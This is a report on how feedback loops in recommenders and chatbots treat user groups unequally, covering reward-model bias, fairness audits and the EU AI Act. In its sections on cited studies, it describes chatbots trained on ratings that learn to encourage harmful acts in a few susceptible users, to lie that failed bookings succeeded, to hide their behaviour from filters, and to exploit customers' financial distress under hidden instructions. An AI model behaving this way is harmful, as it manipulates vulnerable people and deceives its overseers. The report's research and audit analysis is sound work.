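OpenAI now treats signs of distress as a risk to measure. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how it defines types of harm and looks for them using evaluations, user research and real conversations. But such rare signs are hard to detect. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 6% of the people it flags would show those signs. That may be good enough for choosing conversations for experts to review, but a developer who automatically treated every flagged conversation as a failure would mostly be penalising ordinary ones.

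A developer could instead leave flagged conversations out of the return rate, or report a separate rate for them. Excluding 1% of users by mistake would hardly change the average. In its public descriptions of its measures, OpenAI doesn't explain whether it does either.

### Asking people what they want to see

If shares and return visits don't show what someone wants, a platform could ask them. In several 2026 studies, users described the feed they wanted and software produced it. None of the studies focused on distressing posts, but they show how well people can put their preferences into words.

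Many people find it difficult to describe what they want from a feed. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe a feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own. Some participants then answered an AI interviewer's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what kinds of post they did or didn't want. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. A language model used each description to select and rank real posts.

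Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% were neutral. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly. The improvement therefore seems to come from the interviewer's questions, not just from the chance to revise. Such questions could reveal distinctions that sharing doesn't, such as wanting news of a war but no footage of the dead. But the study compared two feeds built from people's own descriptions, so it doesn't show that either would beat a feed ranked by engagement.

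*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked at whether such feeds would shut out opposing views, as the simulated Twitter timeline partly did. Twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 first scrolled through a mock feed for one minute, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among similar posts according to how much they wanted to see such content. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but while scrolling they hadn't engaged with those sources significantly more. One participant recalled liking one conspiracy post and then getting a flood of them.

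The news feeds that participants arranged themselves were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by engagement, and their top posts came from more trustworthy sources. This is encouraging, but participants were choosing for an imaginary person, from 15 posts the researchers had picked for political variety. People may be more broad-minded on someone else's behalf. The researchers also excluded four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common it is for the two to differ.

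Even when people can tell a system what they want, they tend not to keep doing it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. One group had to open the tool and update their preferences on their own initiative. The extension showed the other group short questions while they scrolled. For example, if someone watched several gaming clips and then disliked one, it might suggest adding video games to a list of things to avoid.

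The people who received prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Videos they said they wanted made up 49.3% of their feeds and 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 20.3% and 21.0%. When the feed offered more of what they had asked for, they watched it. This suggests that their earlier viewing had partly reflected what the feed offered, though 15 people are too few to estimate the effect reliably.

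Compass also adds and removes videos directly, but much of its effect came from simulating the behaviour of someone who watched what the user said they wanted. Barua and colleagues had to translate people's statements into engagement signals because YouTube's recommender responded to those signals. If many people used such a tool, YouTube's logs would contain more and more viewing that no person had done, and any later model trained on those logs would learn partly from the tool's interpretation of its users.

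## Whose reactions are counted and who bears the errors

Some people react far more often than others, whatever they think of what they see. A system that learns from reactions will mostly learn the preferences of the people who react most, and other people may bear the errors. This matters more when the two groups want different things. If everyone liked the same answers, people who never rated an answer would still benefit from everyone else's ratings.

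### Equal satisfaction, unequal reactions

Suppose a chatbot serves two groups of equal size, A and B, and satisfies half the people in each. Satisfied people press thumbs-up 0.4% of the time in group A and 0.1% of the time in group B. The logged approval rate is 0.2% for group A and 0.05% for group B. A reward model trained on this log will predict four times as much approval for replies to group A, although both groups are equally satisfied.

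Predicting lower ratings from group B than from group A does little harm if the developer only compares replies to the same person, because belonging to group B lowers the scores of both replies equally. But developers also use predicted ratings to choose training data, as Meta did for its character chatbot. A developer who kept only conversations with a predicted approval rate above 0.1% would keep those typical of group A and discard those typical of group B.

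Unequal reactions also do harm when the groups prefer different replies and the reward model can't tell the groups apart. Suppose the chatbot gives short answers half the time and detailed answers the other half.

| Style | Satisfied in group A | Satisfied in group B | Thumbs-up per 10,000 replies, group A | Thumbs-up per 10,000 replies, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 30% | 28 | 3 | 15.5 |
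| Detailed | 30% | 70% | 12 | 7 | 9.5 |

Short and detailed answers each satisfy half of all users, but short answers get 63% more thumbs-up. After the developer retrains the chatbot to maximize thumbs-up, it always gives short answers. Satisfaction rises to 70% in group A and falls to 30% in group B. Thumbs-up rise from 12.5 to 15.5 per 10,000 replies, so a live test would show a 24% improvement, even though the chatbot satisfies no more people than before. Group B's share of all thumbs-up drops from 20% to about 10%. The next log will contain no reactions to detailed answers, so the developer can't use it to detect the mistake.

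These errors can also harm the people who supply what a system recommends. Ekstrand and colleagues treat suppliers as having their own claim to fairness. A musician whose fans rarely press "like" would lose exposure in the same way, however much those fans enjoy the songs.

### Who gives feedback

The fourfold difference is hypothetical, and researchers have published little about real differences. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both links were weak (0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1). Written comments also varied by region, but otherwise demographic groups gave broadly similar kinds of feedback.

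The survey is a poor measure of how often people give ratings. The researchers sought people who had already given feedback, and more than three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Of those who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Rates appear much lower in logs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for software developers rated only about 0.6% of turns. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the roughly 370 users gave none.

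Frequent users would have more influence even if everyone were equally likely to leave a rating each time they used a chatbot. Someone who uses it every day would send seven times as many ratings as someone who uses it once a week. If daily users are also more likely to rate each use, the two effects multiply.

Newer and larger studies mostly measure a product's user base, which limits who can rate it. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a public log of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. English accounted for 76.3% of them, although an estimated 25.9% of internet users speak English. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of internet users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

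Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports on a survey of 7,533 British adults. Among people aged 16 to 24, 79% used AI tools, compared with 54% of all adults. Only 49% of social media users actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61% in 2024, though Ofcom changed its methods between the surveys. A ranking formula that heavily weights shares and comments therefore takes much of its evidence from about half of users.

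None of these studies shows whether disabled people rate less often, but they plausibly do, since a small or hidden button is harder to use with a screen reader or an unsteady hand. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products and found that feedback tools were often hard to locate. They also say there is little research on how people use these tools. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 people hadn't used ChatGPT's feedback tools, and the most common reason was that they didn't know about them.

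There is some evidence that the groups want different things. Frik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries in which average scores for chatbots hid the preferences of minority groups.

### When badly served users leave

A group can also lose influence because its members stop using the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that retrains on its current users' data in every round. Let λ be the number of users in a group, R the group's average loss (a measure of how badly the model serves it), ν(R) the fraction who stay, and b the number who join. In the next round, the group has

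λ′ = λ × ν(R) + b

users, and ν falls as R rises.

Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups in every round, and the fraction of each group's users who leave equals the model's error rate for that group. Each group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals, which is 1,000 divided by its error rate. If the error rate is 10% for the first group and 40% for the second, they settle at 10,000 and 2,500 users. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all users, so it gives the first group four times as much weight as the second, which may raise the second group's error further.

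A model can come to favor one group even when the groups start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model chooses a single number. The ideal is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. Zero is fair to both. But suppose chance raises the first group's share of users to 51%. The number with the lowest average loss is now −0.02, which gives the first group a loss of 0.96 and the second a loss of 1.04. Under the example's retention formula, about 38% of the first group stay but only 35% of the second. The imbalance grows each round until the model serves the first group almost exclusively.

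One remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. The developer decides how small a group to protect, such as 20% of users, and minimises an upper limit on the average loss of any group at least that large. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 1, a loss of 0.9 counts as 0, a loss of 2 counts as 1, and a loss of 4 counts as 9, so training gives the most weight to the people with the largest losses.

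In a simulation with two groups that started out equal, ordinary training began to fail one of them after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the remedy kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. Each paid worker retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with a system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 workers' answers to simulate the loop. For tweets in African-American English, the remedy raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group.

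This supports the remedy, but it is weak evidence that real users leave in this way. The workers copied tweets the researchers had assigned, whatever dialect they spoke themselves, and only said whether they would continue.

There is better evidence that systems serve some groups worse from the start. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three older chatbots read a short biography of the user before each question. The chatbots repeated more misconceptions, withheld more information and were more condescending when the biography suggested weak English, less education or an origin outside the United States. In a study of recommenders, Mansoury, Dehpanah and colleagues found that women got less accurate recommendations than men (*Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, 2020). Neither result shows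 whether the people affected then stopped using the systems.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge several objections to their remedy. People who deliberately supply bad data also produce high losses, so training could protect them as if they were a minority. The worst-off group in the calculation may not match any real demographic group, and in classification tasks it may simply be everyone the model got wrong. The researchers therefore consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. Some philosophers also object to the underlying principle, which comes from John Rawls, because it can demand large sacrifices from most people for a small gain to the worst off.

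The method needs a loss for every user, but a loop that learns from reactions has none for people who never react or have already left.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

If a reward model favours one group's opinions, every chatbot trained on its scores may pick up the same preference. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and a formula converted the scores into percentages, like the shares of a population choosing each answer. The paper then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

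How closely reward models matched people overall depended mainly on which model was used. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between rankings. The models agreed most closely with people from the American South with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lower.

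Part of this pattern may come from the method. If a reward model scores two answers almost equally, the formula gives each about 50%. That would be a perfect match for a group whose members are evenly divided, but a match of only 0.6 for a group in which 90% choose the same answer. A group with strong shared views could therefore rank low even if the model wasn't biased against those views. Elle also didn't trace the rankings to the people who supplied the training data, so the study can't show that unequal participation caused them.

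All the reward models showed some bias on tests of stereotyping, though not always the same bias. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could correct these biases, so a developer probably can't fix a reward model just by telling it whose views to represent.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the source of the ratings matters. It measures whether people prefer replies that validate the user, including when the user is wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, who came from five countries, chose the less validating reply more often, by 2.3 points.

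The datasets also differ in their questions, replies and instructions, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole contrast. But a developer who trained a chatbot only on the Arena votes could teach it to take the user's side in such cases, which the other dataset would not encourage.

### When a chatbot singles out a few users

A system can learn to exploit a small group as well as neglect it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated the chatbot well when it gave sensible advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rated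 it well when it encouraged the harmful act.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible, so it could recognise them by other differences.

A made-up example shows why training would produce this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users but only 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Giving everyone sensible advice earns 78.8% approval overall, and giving everyone encouragement earns 11.6%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each the response it prefers can earn 80.2%. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for finding the few people it can exploit, but the gain is so small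 that the change would be hard to notice in the average rating.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent it, even when that data made up 75% of the training set, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a travel-booking setting, however, this filter made the chatbot's behaviour harder to detect. The chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded as it had without the filter. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original.

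The researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what a chatbot trained on ratings could learn from such users, but not how many real users behave like them. Similar problems appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Among real users' conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering ones received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, but they didn't test whether training on those ratings leads a chatbot to treat some users differently.

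More recent work shows that many models can exploit vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to steer customers toward an option the model would not otherwise recommend. For example, an airline's assistant had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. When the customer said money was extremely tight, the assistant used this as a reason to take the voucher.

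Twelve of the models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way. Among the nine open models, the hidden goal raised the exploitation rate 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was not an issue. The gap for anxious customers was 6.7 points. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they did. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the 15 models and pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

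These models were following a company's instructions, so the study doesn't show that feedback causes manipulation. But it makes the result from Williams and colleagues more plausible, because most current models can already exploit a person's weakness, and a feedback loop would only have to reward them for doing so.

### Reweighting, separate models and personalisation

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to reactions from people who react rarely. In the two-group example, if each of group B's thumbs-up counts four times, both styles total 40 per 10,000 replies to each group, so the false preference for short answers disappears.

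The log alone can't show that four is the right weight. Suppose only 25% of group B were satisfied, and satisfied members pressed thumbs-up 0.2% of the time. The log would still show 0.05%, but the correct weight would be two. A developer who used a weight of four would conceal the group's dissatisfaction. To choose the weight, the developer needs a separate measure of satisfaction for each group, such as a survey with a good response rate.

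Reweighting also can't satisfy both groups with one style. Separate models could satisfy 70% of each group by giving group A short answers and group B detailed ones, but group B's model would have much less feedback to learn from. If 10,000 members of group B got each style, short answers would be expected to get only 3 thumbs-up and detailed ones 7. There is about a 13% chance that group B's preferred style wouldn't get more thumbs-up than the other, compared with less than 1% for group A's. Dividing people further leaves even less feedback for each group, and two sexes, five age bands and ten languages make 100 groups.

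Both remedies require the developer to know who belongs to which group, and people may not want to disclose their ethnicity or disability to a chatbot company. Inferring these traits from their behaviour may be no better. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that ordinary usage data, such as searches about symptoms or clicks on pages about addiction counselling, can reveal sensitive facts.

Some useful divisions need less personal information. For example, the language of a conversation is already visible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting by features such as whether the user's claim is valid, which could reduce the reward for flattery but wouldn't correct for groups that rarely rate. Training against the worst case also avoids group labels, but it has the drawbacks described above.

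Personalisation, in which a system adapts to each individual, suits the finding by Don-Yehiya and colleagues that about half of users' feedback applies only to the person who gave it. It could also avoid the need for groups, but someone in group B who received ten replies a day would press thumbs-up only about once every 200 days. The system would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as past conversations or a profile, which may contain the same sensitive information that the developer had hoped not to collect.

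Profiles can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a person's character also increased such agreement, even when the conversation came from a different person. Long neutral text slightly reduced it. The models did not learn from the user's ratings in this test, so a feedback loop that rewarded agreement could add to the effect.

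An individual can end up in their own feedback loop, as may have happened to teenagers on Instagram who felt bad about their bodies and saw more posts about eating disorders. Williams and colleagues note that harmful personalisation can look just like a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. If a chatbot behaves badly only with people who have a particular profile, testers with other profiles won't notice.

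A developer could limit this risk by letting users' reactions shape the form of a reply but not its substance. In the example, people in group B could get longer answers but the same advice as everyone else. But form and substance aren't always easy to separate, since a chatbot that learns to give short answers may start leaving out warnings.

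## What a fairness audit of a loop would need to measure

A remedy for unequal feedback, such as reweighting, may work on the current model but fail after five rounds of retraining. Researchers have mostly tested remedies only on the current model. In their 2025 review, Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of work on popularity bias in which 115 of 127 studies evaluated recommenders without updating them. They then searched for studies that tested a remedy over several rounds, in a simulation or on live users, and found that 24 of the 347 papers returned met their criteria.

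Even among those 24 studies, thirteen measured only performance, such as how often people clicked. The other eleven measured fairness, most often with the Gini coefficient, which measures concentration across items and doesn't compare groups of people. Ten of the 24 included a live test, and only three of those ten measured fairness.

### How a loop can pass every audit

A fairness audit of a loop would need to measure bₜ − b₀, where bₜ is the bias statistic after round t and b₀ is its value in the original human data, because the accumulated harm depends on that difference. An audit that checks only bₜ − bₜ₋₁, the change since the previous model, can miss a gradual increase. For example, if the audit allows a change of up to 2 points per round, a model that labels women doctors as nurses 10% of the time can get 1 point worse each round and pass ten audits in a row, even though its error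 rate doubles to 20%.

Small changes from one model to the next are also hard to detect. With 1,000 fresh test cases for each model, a change from 10% to 11% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the auditor can't distinguish it from chance. The change from 10% to 20% is more than three times its margin of error. Comparing each model with the human baseline instead of its predecessor therefore makes slow drift much easier to see, and needs no more data.

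Remedies can also fall short over time. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of a site that suggests professional contacts. Fairness interventions improved outcomes overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run.

One simulation ran for 50 rounds on four datasets. In each round, every simulated user picked one item at random from a list of 30, and the recommenders retrained on the picks. The researchers tested two ways of reordering the list. One made room for less popular items, and the other matched the mix of popular and obscure items in the user's history. On a large film dataset, both kept popularity bias down for the whole simulation, but only when applied at high strength. On sparser data from a product-review site, they sometimes had little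 effect even at high strength.

This is encouraging evidence that a remedy can last, but Holzleitner and colleagues defined fairness as equal treatment of popular and unpopular items. They leave fairness for groups of users to future work, and their simulated users never reject a bad list.

### Drift from a human reference

An imaginary job site makes the necessary measurements easier to follow. It recommends vacancies and retrains every week on its users' clicks and applications.

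Before launch, the site needs a reference that no model has influenced. For example, it could ask recruiters who haven't seen any recommendations to judge which of 2,000 profiles suit which vacancies. Each new model then recommends vacancies for the same profiles, and the auditor calculates the drift, bₜ − b₀. A limit of 2 points would apply to the total drift, however many times the site had retrained. The auditor should keep some of the profiles secret so that the company can't train its model to do well on them.

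Some drift reflects changes in the world. Stoecker and colleagues point out that a loop can usefully spread a popular item if the item is good, and that the difficulty is telling quality from popularity the system created. Repeating the human measurement helps with this. If hₜ is the human value at round t, the drift that remains to be explained is

(bₜ − b₀) − (hₜ − h₀)

Suppose engineering vacancies' share of the site's recommendations to women falls by 8 percentage points. If independent recruiters, judging a fresh sample of women's profiles, would also recommend 2 points fewer, their judgments leave 6 points of the fall unexplained. The recruiters have to be people who don't use the recommender, since it may have influenced those who do.

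The audit should report the level of bias as well as its drift, since a model that perfectly copies an unfair starting point has no drift. It should also report accuracy, because a model that performs badly for every group can have a small gap between groups.

The result also depends on which fairness measure the audit uses. In this example, the site recommends one engineering vacancy to some of 100 women and 100 men.

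| | Women, week 1 | Men, week 1 | Women, week 20 | Men, week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the vacancy | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Qualified people | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Qualified people who see it | 36 (90%) | 45 (90%) | 28 (70%) | 45 (90%) |

The 10-point gap in total exposure has closed, but the equal-opportunity gap has grown from zero to 20 points. A company that chose its measure after seeing the results could report whichever result it preferred.

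Discrimination law narrows the choice of fairness measure but doesn't settle it. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) explains that EU law covers both direct discrimination, in which someone is treated worse because of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend indirect discrimination if the rule serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. American law makes a similar distinction. A loop that learns from clicks may disadvantage women even if it never uses a person's sex, so checking that the model ignores sex isn't enough. The auditor should choose the main measure and its limit in advance, give reasons for both, and publish the other measures too.

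### How much of the data the model shaped

For each group of users, the auditor needs the share of new training examples that a model wrote, labelled or influenced:

share for group g = shaped examples from g ÷ all examples from g

The company has to record where each example came from at the time of collection. Its records should also show whether the person labeling an example saw the model's suggestion first. If the origin of some examples is unknown, the auditor can calculate the share of examples the system shaped twice, counting the unknown ones first as shaped and then as independent.

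An overall figure can hide a large difference between groups. If a model shaped 70% of 9,000 new examples from speakers of the main language and 95% of 1,000 from speakers of another language, the overall share is 72.5%. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, the limit on bias is the calibration error divided by the share of examples the model did not shape. With an error of 1 percentage point, the limit would be about 3 points for the first group and 20 for the second. These limits are only a rough warning, because the theorem requires consistent calibration and applies to the whole dataset, not to each group.

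The share is more useful for chatbots and labelling systems than for recommenders. Almost every click on the job site follows a recommendation, so the share would be close to 100% for everyone, and the auditor has to look at what the site recommended instead.

### What people saw, and with what probability

A useful exposure log records the items the system could have shown, the one it did show, its position, and the probability of showing it to that person. Auditors can then correct for unequal exposure by dividing each reaction by this probability, as in the earlier film example.

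Suppose a job site shows an engineering vacancy to each of 1,000 qualified men with a probability of 50% and to each of 1,000 qualified women with a probability of 5%. About 500 men see it and 100 apply, while about 50 women see it and 15 apply. Men seem much more interested if an auditor only counts the applications in the raw log. Dividing each count by the probability of being shown the vacancy gives an estimated 200 applications per 1,000 men and 300 per 1,000 women, so the women who saw it were more likely to apply.

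With only 50 women in the sample, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. No estimate would be possible if the site never showed the vacancy to women. An audit should therefore report, by group, how often a suitable item had no chance of appearing. Many rankers always show the top-scoring items, which gives every item a probability of either 0 or 1, so they need some deliberate randomness for this method to work.

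Such logs contain sensitive information, but much of the audit needs only totals for each group. Totals for very small groups may still identify people, so a company could let the auditor run calculations on the company's servers and take away only the results, after checking that no group is too small.

### What a signal means in each group

To find out what a reaction means in each group, the company has to survey users at random, including those who didn't react. A simple random sample would be wasteful for rare reactions. For Meta's assistant, 10,000 surveyed replies would include only about ten hearts. Surveying 500 replies with hearts and 500 without is cheaper, as long as the calculation restores the real proportions. If h is the share of replies that get a heart, a the share of heart-givers who are satisfied and c the share of silent users who are satisfied, then

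chance that a satisfied user gives a heart = ha ÷ [ha + (1 − h)c]

If users in one group heart 0.1% of replies, and a survey finds that they are satisfied with 90% of the replies they heart and 50% of all replies, then a satisfying reply has about a 0.18% chance of getting a heart. If another group gives the same survey answers but hearts only 0.025% of replies, the chance is about 0.045%. Hearts from the second group would therefore need four times the weight of hearts from the first. The same survey could show whether a reward model ranks satisfying replies above unsatisfying ones equally well in both groups.

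Using predicted survey answers would defeat the purpose of this check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms found that the same prediction model performed differently across users and kinds of content. Non-response and flattery can distort even real answers, so the job site could also check whether its recommendations led to interviews.

### Relabelling silence and shares

Even if nobody knows what silence means, an auditor can find out how much its interpretation affects the gaps between groups. The company trains the model several times on the same log, changing only how silence is labeled, and compares the resulting gaps.

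On the job site, silence means that someone saw a vacancy and didn't click. Users also share vacancies, sometimes because they suit a friend and sometimes to mock an unpaid internship. The site could train four models, with these invented results:

| Silence | Shares | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a no | Count as interest | 9 points |
| Counts as a no | Ignored | 8 points |
| Left out | Count as interest | 4 points |
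| Left out | Ignored | 3 points |

The treatment of silence changes the gap by 5 points and the treatment of shares changes it by 1, so the company would know to spend its survey budget on silence. Leaving silence out produces the smallest gap, but this doesn't prove that it's the right choice, since that model might also recommend worse vacancies to everybody.

Training a large chatbot four times would be very expensive. Retraining only its reward model costs much less and shows which existing replies would win under each set of labels, but it covers only the first step of the loop. To measure later steps, the company would have to continue training on the new choices, in a simulation or with a small group of users.

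### Harm that averages hide

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot exploited 2% of simulated users. Harm to a group that small would barely change average results, so an auditor needs separate results for small groups, and enough cases in each to interpret them.

As a rule of thumb, if none of n conversations shows harm, the true rate is probably below 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor needs about 300 conversations without harm. A random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include 300 from a group that makes up 2% of users. Sampling that group directly would take far fewer conversations, but the auditor has to know who belongs to it.

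If an auditor tests 100 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look badly served by chance even if none are. One solution is to use half the data to find groups that look badly served and the other half to check whether they are.

Some tests don't need personal data. The auditor can send a chatbot the same request many times, changing only the user's supposed age, language or state of mind, and compare the advice. The auditor can also report average results for the worst-served 5% of conversations, without knowing who was in them. Neither method is guaranteed to reveal the trait that triggers the harm. A person rather than a reward model should judge at least some of the conversations, because the reward model may share the fault the auditor is looking for.

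### A comparison group

A gap that grows after launch might come from the loop, or from changes in the job market. To separate the two, the site can assign some users at random to a frozen model that never retrains:

effect of retraining = change in the gap with retraining − change in the gap with the frozen model

If the gap grows from 5 to 12 points with retraining and from 5 to 8 with a frozen model, retraining accounts for 4 of the 7 points of growth. The retrained model should learn only from its own users. If it also learns from people using the frozen model, some of its training data will be free of its influence, and the loop will look weaker than it is.

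A frozen model also becomes outdated. One frozen in January has no data on employers who joined in March, so part of the difference may come from its age. Comparing against random recommendations avoids this problem. Holzleitner and colleagues calculated that random recommendations in their product-review data would add about one rating per round to the average item. The popularity of the items their recommenders chose grew markedly faster than that, so the growth of the dataset alone couldn't explain the increase.

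Random recommendations show users more things they don't want. If 1% of 10 million weekly displays were random, a group that made up 2% of users would get about 2,000 random displays, which might produce only 40 clicks. Giving that group extra random recommendations would improve the estimate, but its members would then see more unwanted items than other users because of an audit meant to protect them. Running the test for longer is fairer. The site should also keep scams out of the random selection.

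Platforms already keep comparison groups for business reasons. Cunningham and colleagues report that several had assigned users to roughly chronological feeds for months or years, even though those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Tests before a launch typically last one or two weeks, which may be too short to show long-term effects. Facebook removed many of its quality measures for a random group of users. After one month, that group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. These figures concern engagement, but an effect on fairness could reverse in the same way.

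### Who can measure what

Outsiders can make some of these measurements without a company's help, but not all of them.

| Source of data | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | Display probabilities, the origin of training data and every recorded reaction | What silent users thought, traits the company doesn't record and people who left |
| Automated test accounts | How the system responds to chosen behaviour | What real people want, and how they would have behaved |
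| Browser extensions | What volunteers see, alongside their survey answers | Most phone use, and items the system considered but didn't show |
| Data donation | Months or years of a volunteer's own history | Anything the company leaves out of the download, often including items the person scrolled past |

Test accounts give auditors the most control, as in the TikTok experiment with copied accounts, but they can't show whether a platform has served a real person badly. Platforms may also detect and block test accounts.

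Browser extensions and data donation provide data from real people, but usually from a small number of volunteers. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues had 806 participants, so a group that made up 2% of users would have had about 16 members. In data donation, people ask a company for their own records, a right they have under EU data protection law, and pass them to researchers. These records can reveal gradual changes that a short experiment would miss, although people who lost interest and left are unlikely to take part.

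For chatbots, outsiders can measure drift cheaply by sending each new version the same few thousand requests and saving the answers. They have to start early because companies retire old versions. Comparing the answers could show that a chatbot had become more biased or sycophantic, but not whether training on user reactions caused the change.

Only the company can relabel its log, assign users to a frozen model or record display probabilities. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. A credible audit would use the company's internal data, have an outside auditor choose the measures, and check the findings against tests the company doesn't control.

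### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops directly. Its *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to design them to minimize the risk that biased outputs affect the data the systems later receive, and to address any such loops.

The rule appears among the requirements on accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so that its original test data no longer represent what it faces. A developer that tested only on the original data could miss the problem the rule describes.

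Article 15 covers only some of the systems that learn from users. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the job site and the lender in the earlier example would probably both qualify. A film recommender, a social feed or a general chatbot normally wouldn't. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if the company collects reactions and releases a new fixed version every few months. The effect on users is much the same, but a company might argue that each version had stopped learning before release.

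These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that summer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared. Developers therefore have no official standard for measuring a loop or deciding how much drift is acceptable. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time.

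Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Ordinary retraining may not count as a design change, in which case a private job site that launched in 2027 could keep learning from its users for years without having to meet Article 15.

Another part of the same regulation, the new Article 4a, already applies. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends to other developers and to organisations that use AI a permission that developers of high-risk systems already had, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. It specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but it doesn't require the newly covered groups to check for bias in this way.

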